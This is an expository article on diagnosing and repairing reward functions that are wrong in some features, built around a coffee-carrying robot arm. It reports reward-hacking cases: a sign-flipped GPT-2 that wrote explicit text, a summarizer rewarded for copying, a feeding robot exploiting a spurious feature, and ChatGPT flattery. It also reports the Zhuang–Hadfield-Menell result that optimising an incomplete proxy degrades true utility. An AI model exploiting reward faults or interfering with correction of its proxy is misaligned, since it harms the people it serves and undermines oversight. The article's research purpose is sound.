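# Correcting a reward function that is wrong in some features and right in others

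## What it means for a reward to be wrong in some features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn the highest score it can. The rule that assigns the score is called the reward function, or reward. A designer can write this rule by hand, or the system can learn it from people who perform the task or judge its attempts. Neither method usually captures exactly what people want, so researchers distinguish the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward scores behaviour the way the person wants, but the system never sees it directly. The proxy reward is the one the system has instead, either given by its designer or learned so far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the gap between them to the true reward being too complex for anyone to write out in full in practice.

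A proxy reward often gets most things right and one or two things wrong. Correcting it means changing the faulty part and keeping the rest, which requires a precise definition of a "part" of a reward.

### A linear reward, and a robot carrying coffee

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as how far a robot arm stays from a person. A weight is the number that fixes how much a feature counts, and in which direction. A linear reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

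$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \varphi(\xi) = w_1\varphi_1(\xi) + w_2\varphi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\varphi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory (the whole path of a movement), $\varphi(\xi)$ is the list of its feature values and $w$ is the list of weights. A neural network reward has no explicit list of features with a weight for each. It computes its score from raw input, and a "feature" is whatever aspect of that input the score depends on. An error in one feature therefore can't be traced to a single number, and people have to find it by testing how the network scores different inputs.

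A small example will serve throughout, adapted from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. Four things matter: that the cup stays upright, that the arm keeps away from the laptop, that it keeps away from the person, and that it stays close to the table. Scale each feature from 0 to 1 so that more is better. Suppose the person cares about all four equally, so that the true weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), and suppose the robot's weights are (1, 1, 0, 1). The robot is wrong about the person and about nothing else. (The numbers are only for illustration. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1, which would turn every 1 in the true weights into ½. Which path ranks higher depends only on the proportions.)

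Now take two paths, one that passes close to the person and one that goes round.

| Path | Cup upright | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Closeness to table | True reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The person would want the wide path, but the robot takes the near one. The robot still correctly ranks any two paths that keep the same distance from the person. Suppose, to simplify the calculation, that the four features are normally distributed and vary independently and by similar amounts from path to path. The robot's reward and the true reward then agree on five pairs of paths out of six. If the robot's weight on distance were −1 instead of 0, they would still agree on two out of three. A partly wrong reward like this one has errors in some features but ranks most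 pairs correctly, whereas a wholly wrong reward ranks pairs no better than chance, or mostly in reverse.

### Four kinds of error in a feature

The zero in the robot's weights can have several histories, and the remedy depends on which one is true.

The robot may have the right feature but the wrong weight for it, set by a designer or by earlier feedback. The weight might be 0.2 where it should be 1, or it might have the wrong sign, so that the arm moves toward the person instead of away. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term misweighting for a proxy that covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. In its example, a traffic controller should keep both commute time and acceleration low, the latter because it affects carbon emissions, but the proxy gives acceleration too little weight.

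A feature's weight can also be wrong because the examples never determined it. The user who taught the arm was focused on keeping the cup level and clear of the laptop, and in her examples the arm passes the person at many different distances. The robot cannot tell from these whether she is indifferent to that distance or was just not paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) calls such a feature underspecified. This is an identification problem. The examples are equally probable whatever the true weight is, so analyzing them more carefully will not recover it. This explanation fits the coffee task best, since in that version of the task the user pays little attention to the distance between arm and person.

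A third possibility is that the robot lacks the distance feature entirely. For example, it might track the cup, the laptop and the table but not where people are. It then behaves as if the feature's weight were 0, but there is no weight to raise, so someone has to add the feature before feedback can help.

The remaining kind of error is the opposite, giving weight to a feature that should have none. If an apple lay on the table while the user was teaching, and her paths happened to avoid it, the robot may conclude that distance from apples matters. A feature is spurious if it gets weight only because it correlated with what the person wanted. Neural-network rewards can also rely on spurious features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards on about 52,000 comparisons per task, labelled by a known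 true reward instead of a human. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training paths the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth tracked the distance between them, and the network learned the signed difference. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But a robot trained to maximise it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

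A wrong weight, an underspecified feature and a missing feature can all produce the same path close to the person, so the behaviour alone does not show which of them caused it.

### Two faults that lie elsewhere

Some rewards are wrong only in certain situations. A person may want the arm well away from the laptop when the cup is full and not care when it is empty, so no single weight on laptop distance is right in both cases. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study similar cases, including a stove that the arm should avoid only when it is hot. They hold that the person's priorities stay the same while the situation changes how much each feature matters, and they have the robot learn an adjustment to each feature instead of a new reward for each situation. Pan and colleagues describe a related fault, which they call scope. For example, a city that monitors traffic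 speed only on its highways pushes congestion onto local streets. Errors like these overlap with missing features, since one could always define a new feature, "distance from the laptop when the cup is full", and say that the robot lacks it. The distinction still matters in practice because feedback from one situation can mislead the robot in another.

The other fault is a bad model of the person. To learn a reward from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, a system must assume something about how people act on or express what they want. If that assumption is bad, the system can have every feature it needs and still arrive at the wrong weights. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, and they work out how far a demonstrator can depart from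 each model before the inference about the reward goes wrong. Nobody expects a perfect model of people, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the model leads to a similarly small error in the reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) recount an experiment in which a simulated machine learned behaviour that looked good only from the camera angle available to the human judges. The judges' choices reflected what they could see, but the system treated those choices as reports of what they wanted.

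### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

People can teach a robot the weights in many ways, but most robotics research uses three. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by guiding the arm along a good path by hand. In a correction, she changes what the robot is doing, typically by pushing the arm while it moves. In a comparison, she picks the better of two paths.

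*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that comparisons, demonstrations and corrections can all be treated as choices from a set of options, where each option corresponds to a trajectory whose reward the robot can compute. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown to the person. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have demonstrated. In a correction, they are all the pushes she could have given, and the robot interprets each push by smoothly deforming its planned trajectory to pass through the new position. A choice from a larger set gives the robot more information, provided it has the set right. The robot cannot observe which options the person had in mind during a demonstration, so it may infer that she rejected trajectories she never considered.

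The scheme also needs a rule for how people choose. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still relies on it, together with a linear reward, for all three kinds of feedback. For comparisons it takes a form that goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model:

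$$P(\text{B over A}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(B)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the person's choices follow the reward. When $\beta$ is 0 she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the better option. In the coffee task, the wide path has a true reward 0.5 higher than the near one, so she picks it with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2.5})$, or about 0.92, when $\beta = 5$, and about 0.62 when $\beta = 1$.

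Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by how little it assumes. If all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing further about her. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. This is a decent argument for using the model when we know nothing else, but it is hardly evidence that people behave this way. Only the product of $\beta$ and the weights enters the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can make the same choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ from choices requires a calibration task whose reward is already known. Most systems therefore assume a value for $\beta$, usually one for the whole task, although Merker and colleagues give each feature its own.

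### How a learner updates its belief about the weights

A Bayesian learner does not commit itself to one list of weights. It keeps a probability for each candidate list, and each time the person makes a choice $c$ it multiplies that probability by how likely the candidate makes the choice, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$P(w \mid c) \propto P(c \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the robot considers two candidates, the true weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and its own weights (1, 1, 0, 1), and gives them even odds. It shows the person the near and the wide path, and she picks the wide one. With $\beta = 5$, that choice had probability 0.92 under the true weights. Under the robot's own weights, the wide path is worse by 0.3, and the choice had probability 0.18. The probability of the true weights therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.18), about 0.84. If the robot had assumed $\beta = 1$, the same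 answer would have raised it only to 0.59. If both paths had kept the same distance from the person, her answer would not have changed the odds at all, because either choice would have been equally probable under both candidates.

The method assigns probability only to rewards the learner can represent, so no correction from the person can raise a reward outside that set above zero. Suppose the robot loses the feature for distance from the person, leaving it with three features, and she again chooses the wide path because it keeps the arm away from her. On the remaining features, the wide path is no better than the near one for the cup, and it is worse for the laptop and the table. Her choice therefore makes sense only under rewards that favor being near the laptop or high above the table. If the robot starts with even odds between (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), her choice raises the probability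 of the second to about 0.77. The robot is then fairly confident that she wants the coffee near the laptop, although she was objecting to the arm coming close to her.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure with corrections. A person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, which also happens to change the arm's height, and a robot with no feature for her body learns to move closer to the table. The paper argues that keeping a full set of probabilities over the candidate rewards doesn't prevent this, because the learner only compares the candidates with each other and doesn't test whether any of them is right. One response is to estimate $\beta$ too, and treat a low estimate as a sign of a poor fit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu,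 Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) calls this idea situational confidence.

### The four costs of a correction

Methods for correcting a reward differ in what they make cheap, so it helps to count four costs separately.

Noticing refers to how much feedback or time it takes to find out that something is wrong. The arm in the example may carry many cups before it encounters a path on which its reward differs from the person's.

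Locating is the work of finding which features are wrong. With four features there are 15 possible sets of wrong features, and with ten there are 1,023, so a learner that considers every set separately soon needs a way to narrow the list.

Repairing a reward function takes feedback to set the faulty weight, and it can also damage weights that were already right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses this damage explicitly. Its method adds a correction term to the proxy reward and keeps that term near zero on pairs of trajectories that the proxy already ranks as people do.

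Finally, a faulty reward can cause harm until it is repaired. The coffee robot, for example, will keep carrying hot cups too close to people. The amount of harm depends on both the size of the error and how well the learner optimises. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty proxy and lower on the true reward than less capable agents given the same proxy. When average speed was the proxy for short commutes, small networks slowed traffic a little to let a car merge onto a highway, while larger networks kept the car from merging.

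## Why a partly wrong reward can be harder to correct than a wholly wrong one

Five arguments suggest that a reward with one bad weight can be harder to correct than one in which every weight is bad. Each applies to only one or two of the four kinds of difficulty, so the error in a partly wrong reward could be hard to notice but easy to repair.

A wholly wrong reward can be random, with weights unrelated to what the person wants, or reversed, with the sign of every true weight flipped.

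### A small error shows up in few comparisons

Suppose a person answers comparisons and her answers follow the true reward 85% of the time. The learner checks how often its own reward predicts her answers. (The figures that follow are an original calculation, not the results of an experiment.)

A reversed reward correctly predicts 15% of her answers, and five comparisons are enough to detect it. A learner that flags its reward whenever it predicts two or fewer of the five answers will detect a reversed reward 97% of the time and wrongly flag a correct one less than 3% of the time. A random reward predicts half of her answers and takes about ten comparisons to detect.

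Now take a reward that ranks 95% of pairs correctly. It predicts 85% of her answers on those pairs and 15% on the rest, which comes to 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or 81.5%. The learner therefore has to tell 81.5% from 85%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the error, the standard formula for the number of comparisons gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.842\sqrt{0.815 \times 0.185}}{0.85 - 0.815}\right)^2 \approx 680$$

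where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Most of those 680 comparisons are uninformative. Suppose one feature is already suspect, so the learner can identify the 5% of pairs its reward would get wrong if that feature's weight were wrong. The person's answers on the other 95% would be the same either way. On the informative pairs, the learner again only has to distinguish 15% from 85%, which takes five comparisons. A learner that can choose its questions needs only those five, while one that samples pairs at random needs about 100 to come across five informative ones.

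| Share of pairs the reward ranks wrongly | Random pairs, overall agreement only | Random pairs, suspect feature known | Only pairs that test the suspect feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 680 | 100 | 5 |
| 1% | 16,300 | 500 | 5 |

The coffee robot, which ranks one pair in six wrongly, would need about 70 random comparisons.

A partly wrong reward can be harder to correct than a wholly wrong one mainly when feedback isn't directed at particular features. A learner that can identify which features may be wrong avoids most of this difficulty. Merker and colleagues rely on this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where the robot first detects the doubtful features and then asks about them. But identifying those features also takes work.

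The figure of five is also optimistic, because it assumes that the person is equally reliable on every pair. Under the noisily rational model, she makes most of her mistakes when two options are close in true reward, and a mostly right reward makes most of its mistakes there too. For the coffee robot, if the features are independent and normally distributed as before, the gap in true reward on the pairs it ranks wrongly averages only 40% of the gap on all pairs, so her answers on those pairs will be less reliable than her answers in general. The robot can partly avoid this problem by asking about extreme cases, such as a path that brushes past her and one that gives her a lot of room.

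### Human error can hide the exceptions

The figure of 680 comparisons applies only when the learner has the person's error rate, which it usually doesn't. A correct reward checked against someone who follows it 81.5% of the time gives the same overall agreement as the partly wrong reward checked against someone who follows the correct one 85% of the time. A learner that looks only at the overall rate can't distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons it collects.

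When a reward is wholly wrong, human error is a much less plausible explanation for why a person's answers disagree with it. A random reward can seem correct only if the person appears to be answering at random. Carelessness can't explain 15% agreement, because a person who paid no attention would still agree half the time.

Disagreement between people can hide a small fault in a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on people's choices of the best of four texts. When two of the researchers labelled the same questions, they picked the same text about 60% of the time. Pairs of hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on which text was most positive in tone, and 46% of the time on which was the best summary of a Reddit post. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. With this much disagreement,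 a drop of 3.5 percentage points in a reward's agreement with people would be easy to miss.

A learner that estimates the rationality parameter β from the same answers has a similar problem, because it can account for the exceptions by lowering β a little. Bobu and colleagues use a low β as a warning sign, but they concede that a robot can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

A learner can distinguish the two cases above by breaking down its agreement rate by feature. In both, 18.5% of the answers go against the reward. The less reliable person makes random mistakes, so that rate is the same across all pairs, whereas with the partly wrong reward it is 15% on most pairs and 85% on the few that depend on the faulty feature.

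The breakdown needs enough comparisons for each feature and only works for features the learner has. It also produces more false alarms. If a learner runs independent tests on ten correctly weighted features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is about a 40% chance that it will flag at least one as wrong. Human mistakes can also be systematic. Someone who judges distances badly from where she is standing will make the same mistake on the same kind of path every time, and her answers will look just like evidence of a wrong weight.

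### A correction does not say which feature it is about

Suppose the person reveals an error in the robot's reward by choosing the wide path over the near one. Compared with the near path, the wide path scores 0.8 higher on distance from the person, 0.2 lower on distance from the laptop and 0.1 lower on closeness to the table. Her choice makes sense if the weight on distance from the person is above 0.375 and the robot's other weights are right, but it makes equal sense if that weight really is 0 and the weight on distance from the laptop is below −0.5.

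A common way to update a reward is to move each weight in proportion to the difference in its feature. A step large enough to correct the weight on the person from 0 to 1 would also lower two weights that were already correct, the laptop's from 1 to 0.75 and the table's from 1 to 0.875. A random reward would have had no correct weights to spoil, and a reversed reward can be fixed by changing the sign of every weight, without working out which ones are wrong.

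This difficulty can arise even when the robot has every relevant feature. Merker and colleagues note in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that even then, people may not give a clean, separate signal for each one, and that current methods treat inconsistent behaviour on a feature as evidence that it has a low weight. A user who is concentrating on the cup therefore unintentionally teaches the robot that the other features matter little.

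Comparisons between texts have the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues describe labellers choosing among summaries that each had some defect. If one was inaccurate and another left out an important point, the labeller had to decide which defect was worse, and her recorded choice did not include her reason.

A learner with the right features can still work out which one the person cares about from what several corrections have in common. If she pushes the arm away from herself in ten different situations, her distance from the arm increases every time, while its distance from the laptop increases in some and decreases in others. This method fails when two features almost always change together, as distance and direction did for the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues.

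The other solution is to ask labellers for more than a choice. Ziegler and colleagues suggest having them describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two people may disagree about which defect is worst but still agree that the one somebody named is a defect. That seems right to me from everyday experience with editing, but Ziegler and colleagues did not test their proposal.

### Optimisation leads to the place where the reward is wrong

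The counts so far are for random pairs of paths. A robot instead searches for the path with the highest reward, and a path can score highly because its reward is wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, and the person's utility U, which corresponds to the true reward, increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the function C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

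If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

An attribute at its floor may not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this, when each further unit of resource put into an attribute adds less utility. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.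 Under both conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers the person's utility to u or below, however low u is.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer's true utility is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In their simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell below where it started, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. The best possible state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising the proxy gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. A floor of zero limits the loss here, which is why the theorem requires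 a lower one.

The damage in this model comes from features competing for resources, so that improving one worsens another. If the four features in the coffee task vary independently, a robot that picks the best of many paths by its faulty reward gets on average 87% of the improvement it would get from the true reward. Searching more paths doesn't lower that percentage, and the arm's distance from the person stays average. But if giving her more room means passing closer to the laptop, as on the wide path, the robot will give up much of that room for a small gain on another feature.

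The theorem also covers only proxies that leave something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that a proxy may respond to every attribute but be cruder than the person's own values. A coffee robot that puts a weight of 0.2 on the person, instead of 0, has such a proxy.

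A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy that rises with every attribute will reduce the person's utility to a level η or lower exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less to her. In their example, a system running a restaurant is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both are still highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and no customer satisfaction is left. A proxy that includes every feature can therefore still fail if its weights are wrong.

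Cross and colleagues also show that a very small error can matter. A railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A proxy can match human values exactly on the other three but rate the crash highest, so an optimiser would choose the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With twenty switches there are about a million, and random checks would almost certainly miss a single bad one. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but say they have not shown them to be likely, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

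This does not make a wholly wrong reward safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* distinguishes random behaviour from the competent pursuit of a random reward. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and stays on the ground. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result would probably be catastrophic. The optimisation argument does show that a low error rate on random pairs is poor evidence of safety. Only a partly wrong reward can mislead people in this way, because a wholly wrong one would not have a low error rate.

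Optimisation can also help with correction by making the error easier to notice. A robot that takes the near path on every trip gives the person far more chances to object than one that takes random paths. Ziegler and colleagues used this by continuing to collect comparisons of their model's latest texts and retraining the reward on them. For summaries, labellers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's texts.

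Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to work with a proxy that is always incomplete. One is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the robot has to hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react, so her only safe move is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that makes an increase in the proxy possible. She can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resource,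 let the robot make small improvements, and choose again when the balance shifts. If the robot also leaves omitted attributes alone, and she pairs the most valuable attribute with the least valuable one each time, the process converges on the best possible state.

For correction to work, the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy reward. She also has to know how much each attribute currently matters to her. In this model, a partly wrong reward does little harm if someone corrects it in time, so the main danger is noticing the error too late.

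### Competent behaviour gives people less reason to look

Ziegler and colleagues had very different experiences with two rewards, one wrong throughout and the other wrong in one respect.

The wholly wrong reward came from a bug in the code for training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the model was trained towards the opposite of what the labellers wanted. Because the labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

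Even an obvious error does harm until somebody notices it and is able to act. Here the behaviour was plainly bad and was caused by a sign error, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the cord that lets workers at Toyota stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a run that has gone wrong.

The other reward was for summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. But it usually skipped greetings and other preamble, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. On the Reddit posts, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4%. The researchers concluded that labellers may have been checking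 mainly for copying, which is quick to do, and that they themselves had failed to detect and penalise it.

This fits the argument but supports it only weakly. The labellers liked the copied summaries, so their feedback rewarded the fault, and the researchers also blame the fast pace of data collection for poor quality control. Either could have hidden the problem even if the model's competence played no part. A proper test would put the same fault in a competent system and an incompetent one and measure how long people take to notice it in each.

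A partly wrong reward may also be easier to correct than a wholly wrong one. People use a competent system more, so more of them can find its faults, while a hopeless system may never be released. In 2025, for example, users complained that an OpenAI update had made ChatGPT flatter them. And if faults persist because people aren't looking for them, an organisation can partly solve the problem by scheduling inspections whether or not anything looks wrong.

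### What there is to build on

Once someone has found the error, the partly wrong reward is much easier to correct. The coffee robot needs one new weight, and a robot with a random reward needs four. With fifty features, the coffee robot would still need one, and the other robot would need fifty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports experiments in which repairing a hand-written reward took less feedback than learning one from scratch.

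A similar idea appears in work on language models. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. It transfers knowledge from existing, imperfect reward models to the new task, and finds that this can reduce the amount of new feedback needed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* warns about very capable systems, but describes most known cases of reward hacking (systems exploiting faults in their reward) as benign. It says that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective.

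A reversed reward ranks behaviours as badly as possible, but it contains all the information about what the person wants, and changing its sign corrects it completely. A random reward ranks behaviours less badly but contains no such information, so it takes more work to repair. How badly a reward ranks behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how much work the repair will take.

A partly correct reward can also slow learning if the learner trusts all of it equally. In the earlier example, the person chose the wide path once, and the robot went from even odds to 84% confidence in the true weights. If the robot had started 99% sure of its own weights, she would have had to choose the wide path four times in a row to bring it to 84% confidence in the true ones. The robot benefits from confidence in its good weights, but the same confidence in the bad one slows the correction, and the robot can't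 distinguish them until it has located the error.

### The balance, cost by cost

| Cost | Partly wrong reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About 680 random comparisons if 5% of pairs are wrong; about five well-chosen ones | About ten | About five |
| Locating | Many possible sets of features to tell apart | Nothing to locate, since every weight is suspect | Nothing to locate beyond the sign |
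| Repairing | A few weights, with some risk to the good ones | Every weight | One sign |
| Harm on each trip | Usually small, but can be severe when features compete | Large if the learner is capable | Largest |

Errors are harder to notice and locate in a partly wrong reward than in a wholly wrong one. Repairing a partly wrong reward takes less work than replacing a random one, but more than flipping a reversed one.

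A partly wrong reward can do about as much total harm as a wholly wrong one, because its smaller loss per trip continues for longer. Suppose again that the features vary independently and that the robot asks for one random comparison per trip. The coffee robot then misses 13% of the possible improvement on each trip and takes about 70 trips to detect the error, so it loses about nine trips' worth of improvement. A random reward misses all of the improvement for about ten trips. A reversed reward does twice that damage per trip, since it makes things worse by as much as the true reward would make them better, but it lasts only five trips. A smaller error doesn't reduce the total harm, because halving the share of wrongly ranked pairs cuts the loss per trip to about a quarter but quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect the error.

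Competition between features can make the partly wrong reward do more harm overall, because it raises the loss on each trip and may do so without making the error more common among random pairs. Well-chosen questions have the opposite effect. If they let the robot find the fault in five comparisons instead of 70, the partly wrong reward causes the least total loss of the three before someone repairs it.

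## Noticing that the feedback does not fit the reward

Before looking for a faulty feature, a learner needs to check whether any reward it can represent explains what the person did. Bobu and colleagues built such a check for corrections to a robot arm in 2018 and extended it to demonstrations in 2020. Both versions measure the fit by estimating the rationality parameter β.

### Estimating β together with the weights

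The robot keeps a probability $b(w, \beta)$ for every combination of weights $w$ and rationality β. After each input $c$ from the person, it updates them all:

$$b'(w,\beta) = \frac{P(c \mid w,\beta)\; b(w,\beta)}{\sum_{\bar w,\,\bar\beta} P(c \mid \bar w,\bar\beta)\; b(\bar w,\bar\beta)}$$

Every weight vector must have the same norm, here 1, because only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions.

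Raising β makes an input more probable only if it scores above the average that the model expects at that β:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log P(c \mid w,\beta) = R_w(c) - \sum_{c'} P(c' \mid w,\beta)\,R_w(c')$$

A high β fits well with any list of weights that makes the person's input nearly the best available. If the input looks mediocre under every list, a high β fits badly, and the probability moves to the lowest values of β.

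In this example, the coffee robot lacks its feature for distance from the person, and none of its weights can be negative. The person chooses the wide path, which is 0.2 worse for the laptop and 0.1 worse for the table. With equal weights on the three remaining features (0.58 each, to give the weight vector a length of 1), the wide path is worse by 0.17. The probability that she chooses it is then 15% if β is 10 and almost 50% if β is 0.1, so ten such choices are about 150,000 times as likely under the lower β. No other permitted weights can raise the probability of her choice above 50%, and at a high β the robot can reach 50% only by putting all the weight on the cup.

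A low β also limits what the robot learns. At β = 0 every list of weights makes the input equally probable, so the input doesn't change the robot's belief about the weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask when the most probable β is below a threshold for every list of weights. They suggest that a robot assisting someone may discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction protects the weights that were already right, but it's a poor response to a person who is pushing hot coffee away from herself.

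### Twelve people demonstrate a task

To compute these probabilities exactly, the robot would have to consider every path the arm could take. Bobu and colleagues instead used a sample of 1,500 paths, each planned to be optimal for random weights, and considered 19 lists of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They concede that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

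Twelve people then guided a real seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot's reward function had three features: efficiency of movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, but the robot still found the right weights.

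When people instead kept the arm away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low under every list of weights, as intended. But when the people were in a different position, some of the paths that avoided them also avoided the laptop, and one of these paths led the robot to conclude with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Adding the paths that ignored the laptop lowered its confidence again.

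A demonstration could also fit poorly even when the robot had the right feature. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. Under the robot's definition of closeness, the optimal path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, so a natural demonstration looked like a bad one. The robot could identify the right weights from all 12 demonstrations together, but not from a single one.

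### Judging a push while the arm is moving

The full calculation is too slow for corrections, since the robot has to replan while the person is still pushing. The online version therefore estimates β from how efficiently the person pushed. The robot works out how the push changed the features it has, finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them in the same way, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

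$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. (The real method uses joint torques, but I use simple forces here.) Someone who wants the arm lower presses down with a force of 3 and slips sideways with a force of 1. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 straight down, so the excess in squared force is 10 − 9 = 1. Someone else wants the arm away from her body and pushes it sideways with a force of 4, while accidentally pressing down with a force of 3. Her excess is 25 − 9 = 16, so her $\hat\beta$ is 1/16 of the first person's.

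The robot then needs a threshold for $\hat\beta$. Bobu and colleagues had 12 more people each correct a specified feature, with one push per run and no learning by the robot. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct missing features still changed the robot's other features appreciably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something unintended from them.

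With these data the robot can convert a new $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the push concerns something it can represent, also taking into account how well the changed path fits its reward. It then updates its weights:

$$\hat w' = \hat w + \alpha\, p\,\big(\varphi(\xi_{\text{pushed}}) - \varphi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

Bobu and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign. The constant α sets the step size. If $p$ is 1, this is the usual update in proportion to each feature's change, and if $p$ is 0, the weights don't change. In practice the researchers estimate β separately for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

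### Does it help people correct the robot?

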